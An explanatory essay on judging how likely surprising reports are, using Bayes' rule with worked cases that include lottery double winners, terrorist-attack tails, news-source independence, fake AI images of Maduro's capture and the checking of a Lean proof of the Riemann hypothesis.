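Zero is the only one of the three answers for the river that later evidence could not correct. Earman made this objection to Hume's "proof" from uniform experience. If the presenter gives a flood a prior of 1 in a million, photographs and word from the fire brigade with a combined likelihood ratio of a billion would bring the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour. If the presenter had started at zero, the same evidence would leave the probability at zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid priors of 0 and 1 Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

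A zero in the likelihood ratio causes just as much trouble, as one of the researchers found when his daughter, Casey Smith, was born. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 newborn in 250,000, and the test would detect 99.9 per cent of cases. Because the test had never given a positive before, nobody knew its false positive rate.

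If we take the false-positive rate to be zero, as it is in the record, then Casey certainly has the disorder. If we use the rule of three's cautious bound of 3 in 13,000, her probability of having it is less than 2 per cent. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with the opinion of medical experts and estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, which gives 5.3 per cent. Their main advice is to be candid about everything known, including how uncertain it is, instead of relying on a cautious bound. In Casey's case the bound had nearly the opposite of its intended effect, because it overstated how often the test gives false alarms and so made the disorder look about a third as likely as it should have. People who judge reports make the same mistake when they assume the worst about a source to be safe.

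### Palonen's argument

The presenter's 100-year record of the river consists of reports that nothing happened, not personal observations. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, argues that this changes the calculation. If observers often made mistakes, some would have reported floods that never happened. A long series of reports of no flood is therefore evidence that both floods and false reports of floods are rare.

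In Palonen's model, v is the unknown chance of the uncommon event and d is the unknown chance that a report is wrong. Before the record begins, v could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, and d anything from 0 to 0.2. An observer reports an ordinary outcome either because it was ordinary and they got it right, or because it was uncommon and they got it wrong:

P(ordinary report) = (1 − v)(1 − d) + vd

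Swapping v and d leaves this formula unchanged, so ordinary reports lower both estimates at about the same pace. After 10,000 such reports, each estimate is about 1 in 10,000. If somebody then reports the uncommon event, the odds that the report is true are roughly v divided by d, which is about 1, so its probability is about 50 per cent. In terms of Hume's maxim, the falsehood of the report and the event itself are equally miraculous. Without any record, the model gives 90 per cent, and a longer record lowers this towards 50 per cent but never near zero. The rule of succession, which leaves reports out, gives 1 in 10,002.

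Palonen treats all errors alike, so a false report of a flood is as rare as a failure to report a real one. This assumption does little harm for a single observer who reports every day. Each correct "no flood" was also a chance to say "flood" by mistake, so the record directly measures how often the observer raises false alarms.

The assumption fails when the surprising report comes from a different source, or when people have more reason to invent surprising news than routine news. If false reports of an uncommon event are k times as common as the routine record suggests, the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/(1 + k), which is 9 per cent when k is 10 and 1 per cent when k is 100. Palonen suspects that assuming a higher error rate for uncommon events is biased, and says such an assumption would need clear grounds.

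*Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on the website gwern.net, gives the example of a well-known photograph of Theodore Roosevelt riding a moose, which he never did. A respected photographic firm made the picture as political humour, alongside one of William Howard Taft on an elephant, and people later passed it around as genuine. A faked picture of Roosevelt on a horse would not have been funny. Strange stories also spread further than dull ones, and among eight billion people there will always be some hoaxers, some delusions and some satire that readers take seriously. The essay concludes that readers may have to ignore individual anecdotes altogether. That is sensible advice about trends, since one bizarre crime is almost no evidence about crime in general. But it goes too far when the question is whether the crime took place, because readers can still judge that by who reported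 it and how.

Palonen's model also assumes that we estimate the rarity of the event and the reliability of the reporter from the same record, which matters at least as much. We often have separate evidence about the event. Casey's test had given correct results for about 13,000 babies. If those results had been the only evidence about the disorder, the model would have put her chance of having it at about one half. Doctors knew from other evidence that the disorder was far rarer than 1 in 13,000, so her chance was 5.3 per cent.

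Palonen also adds some false reports of the uncommon event to his model, and finds that three of them lower the probability that the next report is true only to about 20 per cent. He concludes that Hume's appeal to past false reports has little force. But when the ordinary record is very long, this probability is close to 1/(l + 2), where l is the number of known false reports. Fifty false reports lower it to about 2 per cent, and miracles and UFO landings have many more than fifty. Palonen's argument works best for a reporter who has a long, clean record of their own and describes something about which we know little else.

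### Which event, and to whom?

The presenter could use 0.98 per cent as the chance of a flood this year. If floods were equally likely on any night, the chance of one tonight would be about 1 in 37,000, and after a week of heavy rain it would be much higher. All these figures can be right, because they cover different periods or assume different conditions.

The best-known example of how much the question matters comes from the New Jersey lottery. In 1986 Evelyn Marie Adams won a large prize for the second time in four months, and *Time* magazine put the odds against it at 17.3 trillion to 1. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller examined the case in a 1989 paper on coincidences. They found that 1 in 17 trillion is the chance that a particular person who buys one ticket in each of exactly two New Jersey lotteries will win both (Kolata 1990). They call it "the correct answer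 to a not very relevant question" (quoted in Singal 2004).

According to Time, Adams was buying 60 tickets a week before her first win and 100 a week afterwards. If all the tickets in a draw were different, she was 6,000 times as likely to win those two draws as someone with one ticket for each, which brings the odds to about 1 in 3 billion. She also played every week, and so did millions of other people in many states. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe, statisticians at Purdue University, calculated that the chance of somebody in the United States winning twice was better than 1 in 30 over four months and better than even over seven years.

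Diaconis and Mosteller called the general principle the *law of truly large numbers*: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." If a coincidence has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to each person each day, a country of 250 million people will have about 250 of them daily, or close to 100,000 a year. The law depends on having enough opportunities, so an event with a chance of 1 in 10^40 per person per day would still almost certainly never happen to anyone.

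Someone who reads about a double winner in the newspaper should therefore start from a figure closer to 1 in 30 than 1 in 17 trillion, because the paper would have run the story whoever had won. But if we ask how likely it was that anyone would win twice, we must also ask how likely it was that some newspaper would wrongly report a double winner. If we then narrow the question to Adams, and a false story was equally likely to name any player, both figures shrink by the same factor and the posterior stays the same, as with ticket 3,714. It is a mistake to compare the chance that Adams would win twice with the chance that any newspaper would get any such story wrong. The 1 in 30 figure doesn't apply to a neighbour who claims to have won twice, because the neighbour would not have reported anyone else's win.

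### Heavy tails

Many surprising reports describe a familiar kind of event on an unfamiliar scale, such as the deadliest attack or the largest loss. Smaller events of the same kind are evidence about how likely the larger ones are. The strength of that evidence depends on how quickly frequency falls as size rises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest terrorist attack in the record that Clauset and Woodard (2012) studied in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, whereas nobody is six times as tall as the next tallest person. Gaps as large as the one between those attacks often occur in quantities with *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which very large values are rare but not extremely rare.

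Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether an attack of that size was an outlier. They started with a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which the database listed as killing 2,749 people. They fitted a curve to only the larger attacks, in most versions those that killed at least ten people. To allow for the small number of very large attacks, they drew a new list at random from the real one, so some attacks appeared more than once and others not at all. They fitted the curve again and calculated the chance that at least one attack would reach 2,749 deaths. They did this 10,000 times for each type of curve and averaged the results.

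| Type of curve | Chance that one attack kills at least 2,749 | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6–17% |

The average estimates run from 11 to 35 per cent. An attack of this size was therefore far from certain, but the record of smaller attacks gave no reason to think it almost impossible. Clauset and Woodard could not tell from the data which curve was correct, so they reported all of them.

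The assumed shape of the tail greatly affects how rare a very deadly attack appears to be. In the version of the power law with a fixed starting point, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and each further tenfold increase makes them another 25 times rarer. Attacks that kill at least 2,749 people are therefore about 2,600 times rarer than those that kill at least 10. Suppose instead that every additional 90 deaths made attacks 25 times rarer. This thin-tailed curve agrees with the power law at 10 and 100 deaths, but it makes attacks that kill at least 2,749 people more than 10^42 times rarer than those that kill at least 10. Someone who had checked the two curves only against ordinary attacks might have found that both fit about equally well.

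Clauset and Woodard's figures assume that the sizes of attacks are independent draws from a process that stays the same for 40 years, which they admit can't be strictly true. A published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), points out that attacks tend to cluster and that history alone can be a poor guide. Someone in 1864 who went by the historical record would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were. The example is a stronger objection to raw frequencies than to the rule of succession, which, after 75 years without a killing, would have given about a 34 per cent chance of at least one. But neither method could have predicted that the Civil War would end, or that its end would lead John Wilkes Booth to kill Lincoln.

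### When the model may be wrong

Some very small probabilities come from a theory or a calculation instead of a record, and they can only be as trustworthy as the argument behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this precise. Let X be the event and let A mean that the argument, or model, is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

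An expert's calculation supplies only P(X given A). Suppose that it is 1 in a billion, that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the event has a 1 per cent chance if it is:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The answer is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would hardly change if the expert had said 1 in a trillion. In their own example, Ord and colleagues give the event a lower chance, 1 in 1,000, if the argument fails, and arrive at just over 1 in a million.

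A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists make mistakes too, even when a great deal is at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist's remark that the Large Hadron Collider had less than a 1 in 10^40 chance of causing a black-hole disaster. That figure can't be a full estimate of the risk, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far greater.

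The hardest figure to estimate is the chance of the event if the model is wrong. A flawed argument for safety doesn't make disaster likely. An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original. The formula also doesn't rule out small probabilities in general. As Ord and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could run a lottery if we could never trust a probability below one in a million.

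Allowing for model error can change how we treat a report. Suppose a report of X has a likelihood ratio of a million. If the prior is the model's 1 in a billion, the posterior is 0.1 per cent, and we would dismiss the report or at best check it. If allowing for model error raises the prior to 1 in 100,000, the posterior is about 91 per cent. On these figures, if X did happen, it is about 10,000 times as likely that the model was wrong as that the model was sound and a one-in-a-billion event occurred.

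In August 2007 several investment funds that traded using computer models lost large sums within a few days. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average. If daily results follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a loss of 5 standard deviations should happen about once in 14,000 years of trading, and a loss of 25 has a chance of roughly 3 in 10^138 on any given day.

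The money was gone, so nobody doubted the losses, and the sensible conclusion was that the model had been wrong, perhaps because it assumed thin tails or took its standard deviation from calmer months. Even someone who had given the model only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and a loss this large only a one-in-a-million chance if it was, would have put the probability of the loss at 1 in 10^12, which is vastly greater than 3 in 10^138. Oceanographers also had to revise their models when instruments recorded rogue waves. When the evidence is a report and not a bank balance, the error may be in the report instead of the model, and a tiny probability from an untested model does little to show which is wrong. Viniar's "several days in a row" is further evidence against the model, because anyone who still trusted it after the first such day would have thought a second one practically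 impossible.

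## How should belief change as more reports come in?

When one source reports surprising news, other outlets usually soon cover it, officials comment, and people post pictures. A second report can add as much evidence as the first or none at all, depending on where it came from.

### Three outlets or one

Suppose a news site announces that a country's prime minister resigned this afternoon without warning. Let the prior be 1 in 100,000, and let the site be 1,000 times as likely to run the story if it is true as if it is false. The report brings the odds to about 1 to 100, so the resignation is still only about 1 per cent probable. If a second outlet with the same likelihood ratio reports it, the odds become 10 to 1. After a third, they are about 10,000 to 1:

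posterior odds = 1/99,999 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 ≈ 10,000

We can multiply likelihood ratios like this only if the reports are independent, meaning here that one outlet running a false story doesn't make another more likely to run it. True reports will agree anyway, because they all stem from the same resignation. But if the second and third outlets copy whatever the first publishes, they would have run the story whether or not it was true, so their likelihood ratios are 1 and the probability stays at about 1 per cent.

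Most real cases fall in between. Let r be the probability that an outlet repeats a false story that another has published, and assume for simplicity that it would certainly repeat a true one. Each later report then has a likelihood ratio of 1/r:

| Chance that an outlet repeats a false story (r) | Probability of the resignation after three reports |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 99.99% |
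| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 4% |
| Certain (copies everything) | 1% |

Outlets that never copy one another can still make the same mistake. Two reporters may call the same misinformed official, or a hoaxer may send a forged letter to every newsroom. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a hoax today that would fool all three outlets. The chance of three independent mistakes is only one in a billion, so a hoax is by far the most likely way for all three to be wrong. Accounting for it cuts the combined likelihood ratio from a billion to about a million, and the odds from 10,000:1 to 10:1. A fourth outlet would add little if the same letter would have fooled it too.

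The first thing to check when judging whether reports are independent is whether they contain original reporting. A story with a quotation or photograph found nowhere else probably has its own source. Stories that share an odd phrase or a misspelt name probably share a source, and stories that credit the same news agency count as one report.

Reports also count for more when the reporters had separate access to the event. A reporter who watched removal vans arrive at the official residence and a reporter who spoke to a minister each had a chance to find out that the story was wrong. A named witness is better than an anonymous one, because other reporters can question the witness, who also has a reputation to lose. Official records help because clerks don't usually draw them up from news reports. The best confirmation often comes from people who would gain from a denial. A rival newspaper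 would gain from exposing a competitor's mistake, and the prime minister's staff would want to stop a false rumour quickly. If they all confirm the resignation, it is very hard to explain how they could be wrong.

### What silence tells us

Every news outlet in the country would want to report a prime minister's resignation. Suppose that, if the prime minister had resigned, there would be a 98 per cent chance of at least one other outlet reporting it within the hour. An hour of silence then has a 2 per cent chance if the story is true and a nearly 100 per cent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.02, so the silence divides the odds of a resignation by about 50. The probability of a resignation was about 1 per cent after one report, and it falls to about 1 in 5,000 after the hour of silence.

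How strongly silence from other sources counts against a report depends on how quickly they would have reported a true event. If only 10 per cent of true stories would have appeared elsewhere within five minutes, five minutes of silence lowers the odds that the story is true by just a tenth. When a neighbour claims to have won the lottery, silence in the newspapers may not count against the claim, because many winners stay anonymous.

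Copying also weakens the evidence from silence. If other outlets would have picked up even a false story 60 per cent of the time, silence has a 40 per cent chance when the story is false, and it divides the odds by 20 instead of 50. A second silent hour does not divide the odds by 50 again, because some true stories go unreported due to an obstacle, such as a court order, that will probably still be there an hour later. Silence counts as evidence only in the places a reader has searched.

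### Why rare events fill the news

If each of 200 prime ministers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of resigning without warning on any given day, we should expect about seven such resignations in a decade. Someone who follows world news will hear about all seven, and may come to think that prime ministers often resign suddenly. But news reports don't cover the roughly 730,000 times a prime minister got through a day without resigning. We need that number to work out the base rate, and we can't learn it from reports of resignations.

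This selection is a reason to disbelieve an individual report only if it lets through a larger share of the false stories than of the true ones. It also explains how a reader can see surprising events in the news every week and still be right to give each one a tiny prior probability.

### Henry and the celebrities

The philosopher Robert Fogelin, defending Hume in 2003, imagined a man called Henry who claims to keep meeting famous people. Henry says he found Woody Allen browsing in a bookshop, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a flight to London and got stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford. We might believe one of these stories on its own, but as the list grows we stop believing any of them. Fogelin concluded that a sufficiently improbable report should make us doubt the witness, whatever makes it improbable, and that we should treat reports of miracles the same way.

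McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, replies that Henry loses our trust by repeating himself. McGrew gives each meeting a prior of 1 per cent, and gives the same prior to the possibility that Henry is an extravagant liar. Henry has an 80 per cent chance of telling a given story if he is a liar or if the meeting happened, and otherwise he never tells it. The probabilities then change like this:

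| Stories told | Henry is a liar | Any one of the meetings he describes took place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| Two | 99% | 2% |
| Three | 99.99% | just over 1% |

Henry's first story makes it more likely both that he is a liar and that he met a celebrity. Both probabilities can exceed 50 per cent because a liar sometimes meets a celebrity too. When he starts his second story, we already think he may well be a liar, but the probability of the new meeting still starts at 1 per cent. The assumption that Henry lies explains every story he tells, while assuming he is honest requires another coincidence for each story.

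McGrew is right that a single report can't go wrong in this way, but the same figures support part of Fogelin's case. If Henry told only one story, with a prior of 1 in 10,000, the probability that he was a liar would also rise to 99 per cent. So one wildly improbable story can ruin a witness's reputation. The story would still be evidence for the meeting, because it would make the meeting about 100 times more probable, though still only 1 per cent likely.

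McGrew also shows that the source of the improbability can matter. Winning three lotteries of 100 tickets each is as unlikely as winning one lottery of a million tickets, but it is a much better reason to suspect cheating. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody has rigged the draws, and that any ticket holder is equally likely to be the cheat. In the large lottery there are a million possible cheats, and the probability that the winner cheated stays at 1 in 10,000. If the same 100 people enter all three small lotteries, there are only 100 possible cheats, and the probability that someone who wins all three has cheated is about 50 per cent.

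The argument against Henry assumes that his meetings are unrelated. If he turned out to be a driver for a film festival, one meeting would make the next more likely, and his stories would support each other.

### Fake pictures of a real event

People can also circulate false evidence of a true event. On 3 January 2026 President Trump announced the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the event that ChatGPT denied hours later. He released no pictures of it for some time, and EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes the fakes that circulated in the meantime. One popular image showed Maduro between two agents of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, and an Instagram slideshow showed him under guard at an airfield. Google's watermark detector found signs of Google's AI software in the first image and in every picture in the slideshow. Maduro's clothes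 in the fakes also didn't match the grey tracksuit he wore in a photograph Trump later posted.

The fact-checkers rated the pictures false and said in the same article that the White House had confirmed the capture. Once we know a picture is fake, we should return to the probability that the other evidence supports. We should go lower only if people are more likely to make such fakes when the event hasn't happened. Here the capture itself gave people an obvious reason to make fakes, since millions wanted to see a picture of it and there wasn't one.

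### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the expected number. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and not as an ordinary paper.

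The proof is correct, but a reader who heard about it that Friday could not yet know this. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the surprising part of the report was that someone had proved it.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Ech-Chatbi (2019), in *A Proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, claimed a proof that used only undergraduate mathematics. An author's fame does not guarantee a correct proof either. Vice reported that when the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah claimed a proof, many colleagues doubted it because it relied on an unfamiliar function.

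Claude had also failed to prove the hypothesis three months earlier, though the attempt, which Anthropic described in August, did improve a related result. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann expected, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American accurately headlined its story *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

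#### Choosing the comparison class

A reader who compared Alpöge's announcement with every earlier claim to have proved the hypothesis would have given it very little chance of being correct. But by November it also belonged to a newer group, the mathematical results that AI companies had announced in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists the main ones. In May, OpenAI's model settled a fairly famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven "Millennium" problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* quoted a mathematician who compared this to the computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess. In October, OpenAI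 released hundreds more results.

A sceptic might have thought of Henry when the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) pointed out that an AI company, or someone linked to one, had claimed for the second time in recent months to have solved a famous problem. Anthropic had also made its stock market debut the day before, so it had a reason to want good news. But the AI results had a common cause, because a model that can solve one very hard problem is more likely to solve another. The earlier results also had better evidence behind them than Henry's word. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, had already listed a Navier–Stokes result among theorems with computer-checked proofs.

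Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted one might come in 2050. According to Williams, a group of forecasters with strong records had given a 10 per cent probability to anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Dividing that equally among the five remaining problems gives the Riemann hypothesis 2 per cent. A likelihood ratio of 49 would then be enough for Alpöge's announcement to make a proof as likely as not. The ratio was plausibly that high, because a serious number theorist would rarely release a complete proof that others could refute within a day.

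#### What the checks added

A claim that a proof was "checked in Lean" can itself be false. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking whether the statement in the code matches the theorem people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. To show how the code can misstate a theorem, he writes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows all three numbers to be zero.

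That problem was unlikely to arise here, because Alpöge and Claude didn't have to write their own formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained one, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes.

Most of the other answers came within a day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the time of each check on the Friday. All 175,187 modules of code had compiled by 16:43 UTC, and a replay through Lean's kernel finished without a rejection at about 18:17. The checker nanoda, written independently by other programmers, accepted the whole proof at 19:05. Another checker, con-leche, accepted it at 21:19 and confirmed that it proved the intended statements. On Saturday the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann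 Hypothesis* (2026).

By then dozens of people had compiled the code. Their agreement ruled out a faulty machine or an invented result, but a bug in Lean could have misled all of them, just as one misinformed official can mislead several reporters. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner, who created the checker con-leche, explains that people use several checkers in the hope that the others won't share a bug in one. Con-leche also comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. But adding more checkers could not have exposed a misstated theorem, since they would all have checked the same wrong statement. To look for that kind of error, the Lean community used two separate tools to compare the theorem with Mathlib's version.

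Outside mathematicians kept checking the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four checks on the University of Waterloo's servers had finished without errors by 21 November. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. The next day it passed Rubinstein's checks, which included six kernels. This version was much easier to check, but it rewrote the same argument and so wasn't a second discovery. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, so the checks were not fully independent of the company. They published instructions that let anyone repeat the work.

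The absence of reported errors was also informative. On the same Friday, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems and had reported them. People were clearly looking for mistakes and could find them quickly, yet the checks of Alpöge's proof found none.

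Some made-up figures show how these checks affect two readers who start from different comparison classes. One gives the announcement a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and the other gives it an even chance. Suppose that a correct proof would almost certainly pass Friday's checks and a faulty one would pass 1 time in 10,000. Give the later checks a likelihood ratio of only 100, since they overlap with the earlier ones:

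| Comparison class | On release | After Friday's checks | After the later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimed proofs of the hypothesis | 0.1% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Recent AI results in mathematics | 50% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |

The choice of comparison class mattered a lot on Friday morning and very little by Saturday. The first reader was too pessimistic but could correct that quickly by paying attention to the checks. A reader who dismissed the announcement and looked no further would have stayed at 0.1 per cent.

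OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three of them within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard says the cause was a sign error and that none of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel is good at catching such errors. But of the 290 results that did come with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. Someone who knew only that an AI company had announced a result could not tell whether it came with Lean code or whether that code proved the main theorem.

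### A procedure for unlikely reports

1. State exactly what is supposed to have happened. Keep it separate from any pictures or details that could be false even if the event is real.
2. Choose a prior from the most similar cases you can find, including recent ones, and don't set it to zero.
3. Ask how this particular report could have come about if the event had not happened, and who would want people to believe it.
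4. Trace the reports back to their sources, and count the sources instead of the outlets.
5. Work out who else would have reported a true event by now. If you look there and find nothing, lower the probability.
6. If a mistake would be costly, look for the check that a false report would be most likely to fail.
7. Settle on a probability, act according to the cost of each possible mistake, and revise it when independent evidence arrives.

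## Do people doubt surprising news too much or too little?

People make both errors. Psychologists have been comparing people's judgments with Bayes' rule for more than half a century. In some experiments people believe an unlikely report far too readily, and in others they barely change their minds when they should. Recent work suggests that much of the difference comes from how strong the evidence is. The way people learn the base rate probably matters too.

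### The taxi problem

A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In this city 85 per cent of cabs are Blue and 15 per cent are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and a test shows that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky posed this problem in 1972, and the most common answer was 80 per cent. Bayes' rule gives a much lower figure:

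posterior odds = 15/85 × 0.80/0.20 = 12/17

probability = 12/29 ≈ 41 per cent

In 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would call 12 of those Green. The witness would also call 17 of the 85 Blue cabs Green, so only 12 of the 29 reports of a Green cab would be right.

People who answer 80 per cent commit the base-rate fallacy, also called *base-rate neglect*. Here it leads to false acceptance, because the cab was more likely Blue than Green.

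### Conservatism

Ward Edwards, another psychologist, had found the opposite error in the 1960s. A typical experiment uses two bags of poker chips, one 70 per cent red and the other 70 per cent blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. If 8 are red and 4 are blue, most people say there is a 70 to 80 per cent chance that this is the mainly red bag. The correct answer is 97 per cent, because there are four more red chips than blue and each extra red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3. Edwards called this error *conservatism* and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

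Later experiments have mostly supported Edwards. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) estimated that people acted as if they had missed 28 per cent of signals, and that they misread 19 per cent of the signals that contradicted what they already thought. That misreading is worrying for surprising news, which by definition contradicts expectations.

The taxi and poker chip problems differ in their numbers as well as their stories. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave one group a problem about urns and another group a problem about cabs with the same numbers. The less common possibility had a prior of 25 per cent and the evidence for it was 80 per cent reliable, so the correct answer was 57 per cent. The average answer for the urns was 52 per cent, slightly too low. With the cabs, many more people answered about 80 per cent, and the average was too high.

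Very few people gave an answer near the average in either version. People tended to focus on either the 25 per cent or the 80 per cent, and the story affected which one they noticed. A witness in a hit-and-run case draws attention to the testimony, while a coloured ball from an urn is easier to ignore. So saying that people underreact or overreact can poorly describe a group in which some ignore the evidence and others ignore the prior.

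Counting cases, as with the 100 accidents above, helps people use both numbers. But Bordalo and colleagues found that this method can fail if the question doesn't mention the alternative, because many people then only multiply the base rate by the reliability. In the 25 per cent version of the taxi problem, that would give 20 per cent, which is the chance that the cab is Green and the witness says so. They still need to compare it with the 15 per cent chance of a false report.

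### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer a simple explanation for much of the conflict. People can usually tell which way evidence points, but they have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Because they know this, they adjust their estimate towards a moderate strength. As a result, they make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence.

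Their model measures strength, S, by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds ± S

The sign depends on which way the evidence points. People get the sign right, but on average they replace S with:

perceived strength = k × S^β

If β were 1 and k were 1, people would follow Bayes' rule exactly. A β below 1 means that perceived strength rises too slowly as the evidence gets stronger. In the first experiment k was 0.88 and β was 0.76, which implies the following for someone who starts at even odds:

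| Actual likelihood ratio | Treated as | Correct probability | Probability people give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52% | 54% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 80% | 76% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% |

People overreact to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8, which is the strength of a report from a witness who is right 64 per cent of the time, and underreact to stronger evidence. Nearly any report worth discussing is above that threshold, in the range where people underreact.

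#### The four settings

In the first, abstract setting, 500 people saw one card from either a green or a purple deck and judged which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, and the experimenters varied the proportions to produce 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from 1.02 to 20. Measured by S, people treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. A follow-up with another 500 people used priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The switch from overweighting to underweighting evidence then came at a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, equivalent to a witness who is right 68 per cent of the time.

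Conservatism had looked so general partly because experimenters had left out the weak evidence to which people overreact. A later version of Benjamin's (2018) survey, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, calls underreaction to evidence "by far the dominant direction of bias". Augenblick and colleagues point out that the 21 papers it covers on this type of problem never showed participants a single signal that was right less than 60 per cent of the time.

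In the second setting, basketball, five hundred fans estimated a team's chance of winning after it scored or missed, and the researchers compared their estimates with those of a calculator based on past games. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about who will win, and fans gave it about 1.6 times the proper weight. In the fourth quarter, when a basket matters much more, they gave it less than two-thirds of the proper weight.

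The other two settings were betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. Augenblick and colleagues therefore compared how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. Suppose a team has a 50 per cent chance of winning that will soon become either 70 or 30 per cent, with equal chances. The movement is 0.2², or 0.04, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.21, which is also 0.04. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal on average. If movement is larger on average, as when the odds keep swinging up and down without settling, people are overreacting.

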